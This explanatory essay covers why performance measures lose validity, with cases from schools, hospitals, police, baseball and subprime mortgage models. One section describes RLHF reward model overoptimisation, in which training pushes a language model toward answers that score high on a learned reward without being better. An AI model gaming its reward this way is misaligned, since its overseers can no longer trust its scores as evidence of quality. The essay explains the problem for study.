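# How Learned Evaluation Metrics Lose Validity, and How Organizations Detect It

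## What does it mean for a measure to lose validity?

A performance measure is a recorded score that people use to judge how well someone or something is doing, such as a school's exam results, a hospital's waiting times, or the percentage of crimes that a police force solves. A learned evaluation metric is a newer kind of measure that produces scores using a statistical model fitted to examples of past judgements, rather than a written counting rule. AI developers use such models to grade chatbots' answers and to train the chatbots. Both kinds of measure often become less informative the longer they are used, and people who study government, schooling and machine learning have all encountered this problem.

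### Measure, target and validity

An education ministry sets a mathematics test mainly to find out how much mathematics pupils have learned, and an hour of written answers is a quick way to do that. In *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, Koretz and Béguin (2010) call what the score should reveal the "target of inference", or target. They consider a measure valid to the degree that performance on what it covers justifies conclusions about the whole target, including the parts it leaves out.

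The American professional standards for testing, as Shepard (2016) quotes them, define validity as "the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" for a proposed use. So it makes little sense to call a test valid without saying what it is used for. A driving test can be good evidence that a person is safe on the road but poor evidence about which of two safe drivers is better.

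Koretz and Béguin make the relation between measure and target more exact by treating a test as a collection of "performance elements", meaning anything that affects either the score or the conclusions people draw from it. Each element has a test weight, which is how much the score changes with performance on that element (formally, the partial derivative of the score with respect to the element), and an inference weight, which is how much the element matters to the target. People rarely spell out the inference weights. Some elements both affect the score and matter to the target. Others matter to the target but never appear in the test, and for a broad subject this group is very large. A few affect the score but are irrelevant to the target, such as familiarity with a test writer's habit of drawing graphs that slope upward.

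When little depends on the result, the gaps in a test's coverage do limited harm, because pupils who are good at one part of mathematics tend to be good at the rest. High stakes weaken that link, because teachers can then raise performance on the tested parts without raising anything else.

### Reliability and discriminating power

Validity is easy to confuse with reliability, which concerns how much of the difference between scores is real and how much is measurement error. Norman (2008), in *Discrimination and reliability*, gives the standard formula:

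Reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

Variance measures how widely a set of numbers spreads around its average, and is the square of the standard deviation. True variance comes from real differences between the people measured. Error variance comes from everything else, such as lucky guesses or inconsistent marking.

Suppose a test's error always has a standard deviation of 5 points. The table shows what happens as the people who take the test become more alike. The last column gives the chance that, of two people picked at random, the one who is truly better scores higher, assuming bell-shaped distributions.

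| True standard deviation | True variance | Error variance | Reliability | Better person scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 25 | 0.80 | 85% |
| 5 | 25 | 25 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 25 | 0.20 | 65% |

A coin toss would be right 50% of the time. The test is equally precise in all three rows, so reliability depends on both the test and the group taking it. The raw scores also understate how much the group's spread narrows. The standard deviation of the true scores falls to a quarter of its first value, but that of the observed scores only halves, from about 11.2 to 5.6, because the measurement error stays the same.

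Discriminating power is a measure's ability to tell better performers from worse ones, and there is some dispute about whether it differs from reliability. Hankins (2007) argues in *Questionnaire discrimination* that it does. Hankins scored 14,761 people's answers to a 12-item mental health questionnaire from a British survey in two ways, first with four possible values per item and then with two. A common estimate of reliability was almost the same for both, at 0.88 and 0.89. But the two-value scoring gave 54.2% of respondents the lowest possible score, so it could not distinguish between them. Delta, an index that compares the distinctions a set of scores makes with the most it could make, fell from 0.96 to 0.73.

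Norman, replying to a later article by Hankins, objects that delta counts every difference, real or not. Norman imagines one person stepping ten times onto each of two bathroom scales. The old scale reads 100 kg every time, while the digital one gives ten different readings between 100.045 and 100.817 kg. Delta is 0 for the old scale and 1 for the digital one, although the person's weight never changed and all the variation is error. Separating real differences from error requires more than one observation of each person.

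Norman seems right about this, and the point applies to any attempt to judge how well a measure works from the spread of its scores. A measure discriminates well only if scores differ and the differences are real. Norman's objection doesn't undermine Hankins's survey figures, though, because a reliability coefficient summarises a whole group and can stay near 0.9 while more than half of the group is indistinguishable.

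### Three different failures

People say that a measure "no longer works" to describe quite different problems. In a hypothetical example, five clinics, A to E, start with scores that exactly match their quality.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: quality and score | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 60 |
| Bunching: quality and score | 86 | 87 | 88 | 89 | 90 | 88 |
| Decoupling: quality | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 60 |
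| Decoupling: score | 70 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 50 | 60 |
| Inflation: quality | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 60 |
| Inflation: score | 55 | 65 | 75 | 85 | 95 | 75 |

In the bunching case, every clinic has improved and the scores are correct, which is presumably what the measure's designers hoped for. But the measure is now much less useful for ranking. With an error that has a standard deviation of 5 points, reliability drops from 0.89 at the start to 0.07, so a league table of the five clinics would mostly reflect chance. *The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector* (van Thiel and Leeuw, 2002) describes indicators that become obsolete in this way because everybody has become good at the work. Since validity depends on use, the scores can still support the conclusion that all five clinics are good when they no longer support any conclusion about which is best. Bunching can also come from the scoring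 alone, as when Hankins's two-value scoring pushed people's scores together without any change in their health.

Decoupling is harder to see because the scores keep the same average and spread as at the start but have no correlation with quality. Norman gives a small example with two sets of scores for ten people. As first listed, the sets agree fairly well, with a reliability of 0.70. Norman then reassigns the second set's scores among the ten people. Delta does not change, because the numbers are the same, and someone who saw only the second set, without names, could not detect the reassignment. But reliability falls to zero, and the correlation between the two sets goes from about +0.71 to −0.71.

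A measure can lose validity without anyone acting dishonestly. Van Thiel and Leeuw retell a Dutch case in which the percentage of crimes solved was falling while the police arrested and prosecuted more offenders than before. Crime had become more violent, but the percentage counted serious and minor crimes equally. The police were also arresting more people in groups for a single offence, which meant fewer solved crimes per offender. The researchers who studied the case concluded that the problem was the indicator rather than police performance.

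Inflation raises the average score without raising quality. The British National Health Service agreed that no patient should wait more than two years for an operation, and the recorded average wait fell. But the wait was measured only from the first hospital consultation, and van Thiel and Leeuw report that hospitals postponed the consultation. Patients waited as long as before, but part of the wait was no longer recorded. If every hospital had done this to the same extent, the figures would still have ranked the hospitals correctly but would have overstated their progress.

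Koretz and Béguin define score inflation in schools as gains larger than the improvement in pupils' mastery warrants, which can happen without cheating. Suppose a target weights algebra and geometry equally, the test covers only algebra, and pupils score 60 in both. A teacher moves lessons from geometry to algebra, and the pupils go to 75 in algebra and 45 in geometry. The test score rises by 15 points because the pupils really are better at algebra, but their mastery of the target is still 60. Koretz and Béguin call this reallocation, and distinguish it from coaching, where pupils learn details of the test that do not matter to the target. For example, one test-preparation book advised pupils to memorise the side ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13, since questions on Pythagoras' theorem usually have whole-number answers.

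These failures often occur together. If only some hospitals postpone consultations, they inflate the average and distort the ranking. Van Thiel and Leeuw call the general outcome, a weak correlation between indicators and performance, the performance paradox. They attribute it to real improvement, gaming, replacing poor performers, and ignoring differences.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

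Two short statements from the 1970s dominate discussion of the subject. The British economist Charles Goodhart made one at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, in a paper that the Reserve Bank of Australia lists as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. His later note *Goodhart's law* (2018) gives the wording as "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...".

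This regularity linked the amount of money in an economy to national income. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation by steering the money supply. There are several ways to count money, and each bank chose the count that had moved most steadily with incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and other disturbances of 1973–74 could explain some of the breakdown, but Goodhart was struck that it seemed worst for the counts the banks had chosen as targets.

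Goodhart's law is famous, but Goodhart calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, and contrasts it with the Lucas critique, a worked-out argument in economics that people change their behaviour when the rules governing them change. Goodhart also suggests that authorities who have announced a target want to be seen to meet it, and may ignore others' manipulation of the figures. The law itself doesn't specify why regularities break down, how quickly they do so, or which ones will hold. Luck could also explain a breakdown. If a bank picks the count with the best record, that record will be partly luck, so the count should then fall short of its record by more than the others do, even if nobody adapts.

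Most people know Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Strathern's "target" is a score that people must reach, not the target of inference. Her wording is also more absolute than Goodhart's original, which includes the qualifier "tend to".

Campbell's law comes from the American psychologist Donald Campbell, who was writing about the evaluation of social programmes. As quoted by Koretz and Béguin, Campbell wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to monitor. Both the number and the work behind it get worse, as Campbell illustrates with policing. Departments under pressure to solve more crimes could distort the figure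 by leaving complaints unrecorded. They could also undermine justice by offering a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which the burglar had probably not committed.

Campbell's law goes further than Goodhart's by relating the damage to how much a measure is used, though it does not quantify the relationship. Campbell admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal and noted that some official statistics, such as the cost-of-living index, seemed fairly resistant to distortion. The law does not explain this resistance. It also concerns only corruption, so it does not cover the five clinics whose scores bunched because they all got better.

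### Training a model against a learned measure

The same vocabulary applies to AI systems, with one large difference in how the measure affects the performer. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes the procedure in three steps.

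Developers start with a language model already trained on example answers. They call the model being trained the policy, because they view it as a rule for producing outputs. The policy generates two answers to each of many prompts, and a person marks which is better.

Next, developers fit a second model, the reward model, to these choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the reward R. The Bradley-Terry formula turns two rewards into a predicted choice:

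P(answer A preferred to answer B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

If the rewards are equal, the formula gives a 50% chance that people choose A. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95%. Fitting means adjusting the reward model until it assigns high probability to the choices people made. The formula uses only the difference between the rewards, so adding 5 to every answer's reward wouldn't change any prediction. An average reward of 8 therefore has no meaning by itself, unlike a count of 8 crimes solved.

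In the last step, the policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. For each answer, the penalty is a constant, β, times the logarithm of the answer's new probability divided by its original probability. Averaged over the new policy's answers, that logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and the starting policy. Wolf and colleagues set β at 0.0001, so an answer ten times as probable as before loses only about 0.0002 of reward.

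Here the reward is the measure, the policy is the performer, and the target is the quality people had in mind when they chose between answers. The policy needs no motive to game the reward, because the algorithm strengthens whatever raises it, whether or not a person would have liked the result. The reward model learned people's preferences from the starting policy's answers. As training goes on, the policy writes different answers, and, as Wolf and colleagues point out, the reward model has to score kinds of answers it has never seen. High reward went with human approval among the old answers, which is an observed regularity in Goodhart's sense, and training puts pressure on it. Researchers call it overoptimisation when training continues past the point where higher reward still means better answers. Teachers may need several rounds of exams to learn what a test rewards, whereas in Wolf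 and colleagues' experiments the policy went through 6,000 training steps against each reward model before anyone collected new preferences.

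## Why do performance measures stop separating good from poor performers?

Van Thiel and Leeuw took their four causes of the performance paradox from a theory that Meyer and Gupta published in 1994. Marshall Meyer, a management professor at the Wharton School, developed it further in *Rethinking Performance Measurement* (2002). According to the theory, measures lose variance as people use them, sometimes quickly, and so can no longer separate good performance from bad, which Meyer calls "running down."

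### Running down and the search for replacements

In *Finding performance*, a chapter in Neely's *Business Performance Measurement* (2002), Meyer turns the theory into a "use-it-and-lose-it principle". The longer and harder people use a measure, the less information it yields, so they have to keep finding new measures.

The new measure has to differ from the old one. If every ward in a hospital now scores about 95 for cleanliness, a second cleanliness score that tracks the first will also be near 95 everywhere. A score that still varies, such as the number of patients' complaints, is more useful to managers because it doesn't track the old one. An organization that goes through this several times ends up with a collection of measures that barely correlate. Meyer reports that across firms, profitability, market share, customer satisfaction and operating efficiency usually correlate weakly,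 and sometimes negatively.

Measurement error can also produce weak correlations. If two tests of the same ability have independent errors of equal size, the correlation between them equals their reliability, which falls as the test-takers become more alike in that ability. So when a run-down measure correlates weakly with its replacement, managers can't conclude that the new one captures something the old one missed.

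Surveys by the Institute of Management Accountants, an American professional body, suggest that firms keep replacing their measures. Meyer's chapter reports that 35% of respondents had helped to change their company's measurement system in 1992, and 63% in 1996. But the share who thought their measures supported management's objectives poorly or less than adequately was 35% in 1992 and 43% in 1996, and Meyer's book gives 33% for 2001. These results fit the theory, but they would also fit if consultants were persuading firms to buy new measures that are no better than the old. The samples also differed, with 350 large companies in 1992 and about 1,300 companies of all sizes in 1996.

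### The four processes

A hypothetical health service can illustrate all four causes. It has several hundred clinics, whose quality follows a bell curve with an average of 60 points and a standard deviation of 10. At the start, each clinic's score equals its quality.

Positive learning, meaning real improvement, narrows the spread of scores only if weaker performers gain more than stronger ones. A uniform gain of 8 points would leave the differences unchanged. Weak performers often catch up because they can copy strong ones, who may have little room left to improve. If a clinic scoring 40 improves by 16 points, one at 60 by 8 and one at 80 not at all, with gains at other clinics following the same straight line, the average rises from 60 to 68 and the standard deviation falls from 10 to 6. The scores still match quality, but if they had a measurement error of 5 points, their reliability would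 fall from 0.80 to 0.59.

Perverse learning means discovering what the measure counts and raising that without raising the performance people want. Meyer describes a financial services firm, under the pseudonym Global Financial Services, whose Western region tried between 1993 and 1996 to pay staff for both financial and non-financial results. It began with a formula that gave each result a fixed weight. Staff learned to game the formula and earned substantial bonuses without improving profits. Management then made bonuses conditional on minimum financial and customer satisfaction results, which made the formula hard to explain. Finally, management let supervisors use their judgement to weigh the results. This took a lot of time, staff could not understand how the firm had set their pay, and financial results came to dominate the decisions.

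Whether gaming narrows the spread of scores depends on who does it. If half the clinics, good and bad alike, each add 20 undeserved points, the average rises from 60 to 70, but the standard deviation also rises, from 10 to about 14, and the correlation between score and quality falls from 1 to 0.71. Once the other half also add 20 points, the standard deviation returns to 10 and the correlation to 1, but the average is 80, which is 20 points too high. Gaming narrows the spread when low scorers do most of it, or when many performers reach the top of the scale.

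Selection replaces low performers with better ones. If the health service closes every clinic scoring below 60 and opens new ones as good as those that remain, the average score becomes 68 and the standard deviation becomes 6, even though no clinic has improved.

This is easily confused with performers selecting their clients. Van Thiel and Leeuw describe labour exchange agencies that are meant to help the people who most need it, such as those with little education, but are measured by the number of people they place in jobs. An agency scores best by taking clients who would find work easily, and some Belgian welfare services did skip difficult clients in favour of easy ones. In Meyer's terms this is perverse learning, because the performers stay the same and only their scores improve.

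Meyer defines suppression as withholding performance data when differences persist. If every clinic below 60 stops publishing its score, the published average becomes 68 and the standard deviation 6, even though the clinics have not changed. Van Thiel and Leeuw list a similar practice within organizations, reporting only on the most efficient departments, as a way of hiding poor performance.

| Process | What happened | Reported average | Reported spread | True average | True spread |
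|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 60 | 10 | 60 | 10 |
| Positive learning | Weak clinics improved most | 68 | 6 | 68 | 6 |
| Perverse learning | Weak clinics inflated their scores most | 68 | 6 | 60 | 10 |
| Selection | Better clinics replaced those below 60 | 68 | 6 | 68 | 6 |
| Suppression | Clinics below 60 withheld their scores | 68 | 6 | 60 | 10 |

The last four rows have the same reported average and spread, though patients are better off in only two of them. Meyer concedes that the causes of running down are "often indistinguishable". They would be slightly easier to tell apart in practice than in this example, because selection and suppression at a fixed cut-off would leave a sharp lower edge in the scores. A list of clinics would also help, since selection changes which clinics are on it and suppression leaves some of them without scores. Positive and perverse learning are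 harder to tell apart, because doing so requires other evidence of quality.

For firms, Meyer thinks such evidence is unavailable in principle. Meyer defines a firm's economic performance as the present value of the cash it has yet to earn. Nobody can observe that today, so every available measure is "second best". The summary of the chapter *The running down of performance measures* concludes that people improve whatever others measure, and that it can be difficult to tell whether performance has improved too. This seems too pessimistic for a clinic or a school, where re-examining the same patients or pupils can show a good deal about current quality.

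### What happened to batting averages

Meyer's best-known illustration comes from American baseball, which has more than a century of records. A player's batting average is hits divided by official attempts, called at bats. It is written to three decimal places, and each thousandth is called a "point". The league average is usually near .260, and .400 is exceptional. In nine of the thirty seasons from 1901 to 1930, at least one player reached .400. No one in the American or National League has done so since Ted Williams hit .406 in 1941.

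Meyer charts the narrowing spread of batting averages by year, using the standard deviation and the gaps between the mean and the highest and lowest tenths of players. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould had already offered an explanation for this narrowing in his magazine article *Losing the Edge* (1983).

Gould proposed that .400 hitters disappeared because the whole distribution of batting averages had narrowed. The usual explanations were that players had become worse or that pitching and fielding had improved, but Gould noticed that average hitting had barely changed. The American League hit .259 in 1911–20 and .257 in 1951–60, yet the first decade had three seasons with a .400 hitter and the second had none. If the distribution had narrowed, the worst averages should also have risen towards the league average.

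To test this, Gould took the five highest and five lowest batting averages among regular players in each league and season, and averaged their distances from the league average by decade. The best hitters were 91 points above the league average in the nineteenth century, 81 in 1901–30, and 69 from 1931 onwards. The worst hitters were 71 points below it early in the nineteenth century records and 54 below by the century's end. The worst hitters' gap then fell to the mid-40s and later to the mid-30s, but returned to the 40s in the 1970s, after the leagues had added teams and needed more players.

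Gould's explanation is that the game became standardized. Early hitters could exploit fielders who had not yet worked out where to stand. Over time players and managers found the best methods of pitching, fielding and batting, and everyone adopted them. Dan Fox's *The Myth of the Golden Age*, in Baseball Prospectus, extends the data to 2006 and describes a second part of the argument, from Gould's 1996 book *Full House*. The human body limits how well anyone can play, so as average play improves, the best players have less room to stand out. Fox calculates that a .400 batting average was 2.7 standard deviations above the mean for regular players in the 1920s and 3.98 above it in the 1990s. If batting averages followed a bell curve, about one player in 290 would exceed .400 in the 1920s, and about one in 29,000 in the 1990s.

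This looks like positive learning, except that the average score did not rise. Pitchers improved along with batters, and officials changed the rules to keep the two in balance. After the American League average fell to .230 in 1968, they lowered the pitcher's mound and made the strike zone smaller. A measure that depends on opponents can therefore stop separating good from poor performers even if its average stays the same.

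Miceli (2005) reaches the same result through selection. In *Minimum Quality Standards in Baseball*, a player's batting average depends on the player's ability divided by the league's average ability. Better scouting keeps out weak players and raises the league's average ability, so a top player's batting average falls even if the player's ability stays the same. Suppose abilities are spread evenly from 40 to 100, with an average of 70, and an average player hits .260. The best player then hits .260 × 100/70, or .371, and the worst hits .149. If scouts reject everyone below 70, average ability rises to 85, the best player's batting average falls to .306, and the worst remaining player hits .214.

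Gould and Miceli cannot both be describing the main cause, but both accounts predict the narrowing that Gould found. Fox adds evidence from pitchers, who also had to bat. Clubs choose pitchers for their pitching, so their batting ability should have changed little over the years. Their batting has declined relative to that of other players since 1871, except for a rise during the Second World War, when minor-league players filled in for those in military service. This is good evidence that the other players improved, but it does not show whether they improved by learning or because clubs selected better ones.

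More detailed statistics do not remove the difficulty. *Comparing baseball players across eras via novel Full House Modeling* (2022) estimates the size of the talent pool for each season and uses it to connect talent with recorded performance. It ranks more modern players near the top than many other methods do. But its rankings depend on the talent pool estimates being correct, and we cannot check those estimates from the players' scores alone.

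### Adaptation to a measure or a maturing game?

Neither Gould nor Miceli claims that using batting averages helped narrow their spread. Fielders would have learned where to stand, and clubs would have looked for better players, even if nobody had ever calculated a batting average. Meyer's principle is that using a measure makes it worse at separating good from poor performers. The baseball evidence would support this only if the spread of batting averages had narrowed more than that of comparable statistics that attracted less attention.

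Leonard (1995) set out part of this test in *The decline of the .400 Hitter*, pointing out that if Gould is right, the spread of other baseball measures should narrow too. Fox's figures suggest that it did. In the three decades to 2006, variation fell in batting average, slugging percentage (which gives more credit for longer hits) and OPS (which adds slugging percentage to how often a player reaches base). But a hit raises all three statistics, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent measures would be.

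Fox finds that teams' winning percentages also moved closer together. This is more telling because winning is the goal itself, and a team can raise its percentage only by winning more often. Baseball is therefore strong evidence that a field's maturing can reduce the variance in its measures, but it offers little support for the idea that measuring performance caused the reduction.

Batting average also lost less of its ability to separate good hitters from poor ones than the disappearance of .400 hitters suggests. Miceli's table gives league averages of .288 for the 1920s and .266 for the 1990s. Combined with Fox's distances from .400, these averages imply standard deviations of about 41 and 34 points. Luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 20 points over 500 at bats, so the reliability of a season's batting average was about 0.76 in the 1920s and 0.66 in the 1990s. Regular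 players hit somewhat better than the league average, so both reliability estimates are probably a little high, but the drop between them would be similar.

Some of the earliest narrowing may have come from better measurement. Gould notes that schedules in the 1870s varied from 65 to 85 games, and luck affects averages more over a short season. As schedules lengthened to 130 games or more in the 1890s, the spread due to luck shrank, which would have made the measure more reliable.

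### Hospitals, reactors, banks and money funds

Meyer's other examples come from fields in which managers, regulators or investors watch the numbers closely. Meyer charts the average length of a patient's stay, by year, in non-profit, for-profit and government hospitals. A shorter stay may mean better surgery or a hospital that sends patients home too early, and the figure is the same in both cases. The three group averages are also weak evidence about individual hospitals, because the groups could converge completely while good and bad hospitals within each group differed as much as before.

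Meyer compares the ten best and ten worst nuclear plants by their number of scrams, or emergency reactor shutdowns. Such counts become worse at separating safer plants from less safe ones as they approach zero, even if the plants' relative safety stays the same. If shutdowns occur at random, a plant that averages 8 a year will record more than a plant that averages 4 in 85% of years. If the averages fall to 1 and 0.5, the worse plant will record more in only 47% of years, and the two will tie in another 35%. Both plants would be much safer, but a single year's count would no longer reliably identify the worse one.

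An analyst who picks the ten best and ten worst plants from one year's record will partly be picking lucky and unlucky ones, so the gap between the two groups will tend to shrink the following year even if no one has learned anything. Choosing both groups afresh each year avoids this.

Meyer also charts commercial banks' return on assets, their profit as a share of what they own. Competition is another possible explanation for convergence in this measure. *Organizational Performance as a Dependent Variable* warns researchers that a performance advantage is "competitively unstable". Other firms copy whatever produces high returns, so returns can converge even if nobody uses them to reward or rank anyone.

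A measure can also regain its spread, as the yields of money market funds did. These funds pool investors' cash and lend it for short periods, and investors compare them by yield, the return they pay. Meyer charts the standard deviation of yields among American funds. Regulation kept differences small by limiting funds to short-term debt that met strict safety rules. Before August 2007, the dispersion of yields was less than 0.30 percentage points. It grew to more than 1.50 points when the financial crisis raised the yields on riskier debt that the rules still allowed.

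Investors could once again tell funds apart by their yields, but a higher yield could now mean only that the fund was taking more risk. In *How Safe Are Money Market Funds?*, Kacperczyk and Schnabl (2013) found that investors strongly favored funds with higher yields when moving their money, which gave funds a reason to take risks, and that funds suffered runs as a result. The differences between yields were real, so the measure would have passed Norman's test of discrimination, but anyone who read them as differences in safety or skill would have been badly misled.

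### Unintended and deliberate paradoxes

Running down is a loss of variance in a measure. It is related to, but different from, the performance paradox, which is a weak correlation between reported and actual performance. Van Thiel and Leeuw treat running down as the cause of the paradox, but their two main cases, the British waiting lists and the Dutch police, don't depend on scores bunching together.

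Van Thiel and Leeuw call the hospitals' postponed consultations a deliberate paradox and attribute them to perverse learning. The police case was unintended, and the error made the police look worse instead of better. Group crime can lower the percentage of crimes solved even when the police catch more offenders. Suppose a police force records 1,000 crimes in each of two years. In the first year it catches 100 offenders and so solves 250 crimes. In the second it catches 150, but many of them acted together, so the arrests solve only 200 crimes and the percentage solved falls from 25% to 20%.

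The police indicator failed because crime changed while the counting rule stayed the same. None of Meyer and Gupta's four processes fits this case, since the police did not learn to improve the number and nobody replaced weak forces or withheld results. The four processes therefore can't be a complete list of the ways a measure loses validity, even though van Thiel and Leeuw present the police as an example of the same paradox.

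They give separate causes for unintended paradoxes. Governments may ask for too few indicators to cover the work, or set vague and conflicting goals that no indicator can represent. Some goals are also hard to quantify. For example, most indicators at the Dutch armed forces' logistics command covered internal management rather than its main work, probably because management indicators were easier to devise. Heavy monitoring adds to the risk, since people learn what their superiors look at and concentrate on it.

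In their account, a deliberate paradox can arise only where the conditions for an unintended one already exist. Hospitals could shorten the recorded wait only because the rule did not count the time before the first consultation. Many public bodies also have no competitors to be compared with and cannot go bankrupt, which makes it easier for them to get away with misleading reports.

The unintended and deliberate kinds are hard to separate. Van Thiel and Leeuw describe agencies' preference for easy clients as an unintended result of the indicators, but also list it among the deliberate strategies. The difference is what the staff intended, which can't be inferred from the scores. Intent matters for assigning blame, but the direction of the error is more useful for repairing the indicator, because a government may punish people who are doing well if the indicator understates their performance.

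### Measures that kept their information

Van Thiel and Leeuw ended their 2002 article by asking academics to formulate and test theories of the paradox. They had some evidence that the behaviour is common. In a survey of 104 British primary head teachers, respondents described all of the eight side effects on Peter Smith's list except ossification, in which monitoring paralyses an organization. One of those they described was focusing on whatever the indicators count at the expense of everything else. The survey shows that schools react to measures, but not how much variance the measures lose.

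Some evidence suggests that measures lose their ability to separate performers in steps rather than steadily with use. In Gould's data, the gap between the best hitters and the league average stayed between 67 and 70 points in every decade from the 1930s to the 1970s, even though fans and clubs kept using batting averages throughout. According to Fox, variation fell again afterwards.

Pitching statistics are a weaker exception. Andres, in *Can Stephen Jay Gould’s theory explain*, looked at the Triple Crown, which goes to a player who leads the league in three statistics at once. Nine batters won it in the 34 seasons before 1967, and after that year only one did, in 2012. Pitchers won their version seven times in the earlier period and ten times since 1967, so it did not become noticeably rarer. Andres suggests that a pitcher's statistics depend more on teammates than a batter's do. However,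 a Triple Crown shows only who came first, and someone leads each statistic even when the players are very close together.

Meyer gives an example of measures that kept predicting what the owner cared about. Ed Moldt's company, Envirosystems, leased sanitary waste treatment plants to places such as mobile home parks and construction sites. Moldt tracked new leases, ending leases, and the postcards the company sent to newly listed consulting engineers, who tended to file the card and call when a project needed a plant. According to Meyer, these three numbers predicted revenue to within 1–2% over the next five to eight years, even though Moldt also used measures to motivate and pay managers.

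Several things probably protected these measures. The company had no real competition, its technology was stable, and customers could not cancel their leases, so each new lease committed the customer to future payments. The postcards would have been easier to abuse, since a manager could have sent them to people with no use for a treatment plant. But Moldt also watched profits and chose the measures by trial and error, usually finding the right ones after two or three attempts. He used them to forecast one company's revenue, so they could keep working even if performers did not differ.

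## What happens when the measure is a model fitted to past behaviour?

Ed Moldt found his measures by trial and error, keeping the ones that predicted revenue. Fitting a statistical model automates that search. An analyst supplies thousands of past cases, each with its outcome and some facts about it, and a program finds the weights on those facts that would have best predicted the outcomes. Reward models and lenders' credit scores both come from this procedure.

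A fitted model's weights describe how people behaved before anyone judged them by the score. Suppose careful people tend to keep a savings account open for years and also tend to repay their loans. The model will then give a higher score to applicants with old savings accounts, although the accounts do nothing to help anyone repay. Once applicants learn this, careless people can keep old accounts open too. A written counting rule is partly protected from this problem, because a count of solved crimes still measures how many crimes were solved even when it is a poor guide to police work. A fitted score is meaningful only while the correlations behind it hold, and they can change without any visible change in the score.

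### Mortgage defaults, 1997–2006

American subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with poor credit records, are a well-documented case. Lenders securitized many of these loans by selling them into pools that backed securities for investors. The securitized share of new subprime loans rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) examines how this increase affected statistical models of default.

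They call information hard if an outsider can verify it and soft otherwise. Hard information includes the borrower's FICO credit score and the loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan as a percentage of the home's value. Soft information includes a loan officer's suspicion that the borrower may soon lose a job. Soft information takes time to collect, and a lender that keeps its loans has good reason to spend that time. Investors can't verify soft information, so they pay the same price for any two loans with the same documents and interest rate, and a lender that sells its loans gains little from collecting it.

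In a hypothetical pool of 100 loan applicants with identical documents, 20 would default. A loan officer who interviews them can spot 15 of the 20. A lender that keeps its loans rejects those 15, and 5 of the remaining 85 borrowers default, or about 6%. An analyst who fits a model to these loans will conclude that about 6% of applicants with such documents default. If the lender starts selling its loans and stops interviewing, all 100 applicants get loans and 20% default, even though the applicants are the same and their documents are still accurate.

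To look for this effect, Rajan and colleagues used a commercial database that covered over 90% of securitized subprime loans by 2006. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to 267,511 loans from 1997 to 2000. The model predicted default within 24 months from the credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate, loan type, prepayment penalty and documentation level. They kept the weights fixed and applied the model to loans from 2001 to 2006. In the table, the predicted rate is the actual rate minus the average error they report.

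| Year of loan | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Error (points) | Share of defaults missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 | 25% |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 | 33% |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 | 42% |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 | 56% |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 | 70% |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 | 77% |

The model rated the 2006 loans safer than the 2001 loans, but they defaulted twice as often. The model also became worse at separating risky loans from safe ones. A common index of fit fell from 7% on the original loans to about 3% on the 2001 loans and 1% on the 2006 loans.

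Some of the fall in predicted defaults may have come from the general fall in mortgage rates in the early 2000s, not from lenders' incentives. The model uses a low interest rate as a sign of a safe borrower. With the fitted weight for fully documented loans, a rate 3 percentage points lower halves the predicted odds of default, whatever the reason for the lower rate.

Other results support the soft-information explanation more directly. In 1997, credit scores and loan-to-value ratios accounted for 3% of the variation in interest rates, which suggests that lenders were using other information to set them. By 2006 they accounted for 50%. The model also did worst where soft information should matter most, among borrowers with low credit scores and little documentation. When Rajan and colleagues refitted it each year on all earlier loans, the errors for 2001 were 3.4 points with low documentation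 and 3.8 points with full documentation. For 2006 they were 20.1 and 9.8 points.

A placebo test predicted defaults on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000, when lenders still securitized relatively few loans. Its average errors were below 1 point and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

They also considered whether borrowers had gamed their credit scores. Borrowers who had temporarily raised their scores should see them drop soon after getting the loan. Such drops were more common among borrowers with high scores, but the model's largest errors were among those with low scores. So the adaptation seems to have come mainly from lenders, who didn't need to falsify anything. In the journal version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (2015), Rajan and colleagues put more emphasis on lenders' incentive to make loans that look good on the reported characteristics even when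 unreported ones suggest the borrower is riskier. This resembles teachers shifting lessons towards tested topics.

### How much of the error came from lenders?

The obvious alternative explanation is the fall in American house prices, which dropped by over 27% in the five and a half years after their July 2006 peak. To test this, Rajan and colleagues gave the yearly refitted model the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after the loan, which no forecaster could have known. The error fell from 8.3 to 4.9 points for 2005 loans and from 15.1 to 6.1 for 2006 loans. Falling prices therefore account for more than half of the error that remained after refitting for 2006 loans, but they explain little of the error for 2001–2004, when most borrowers' homes were still gaining value.

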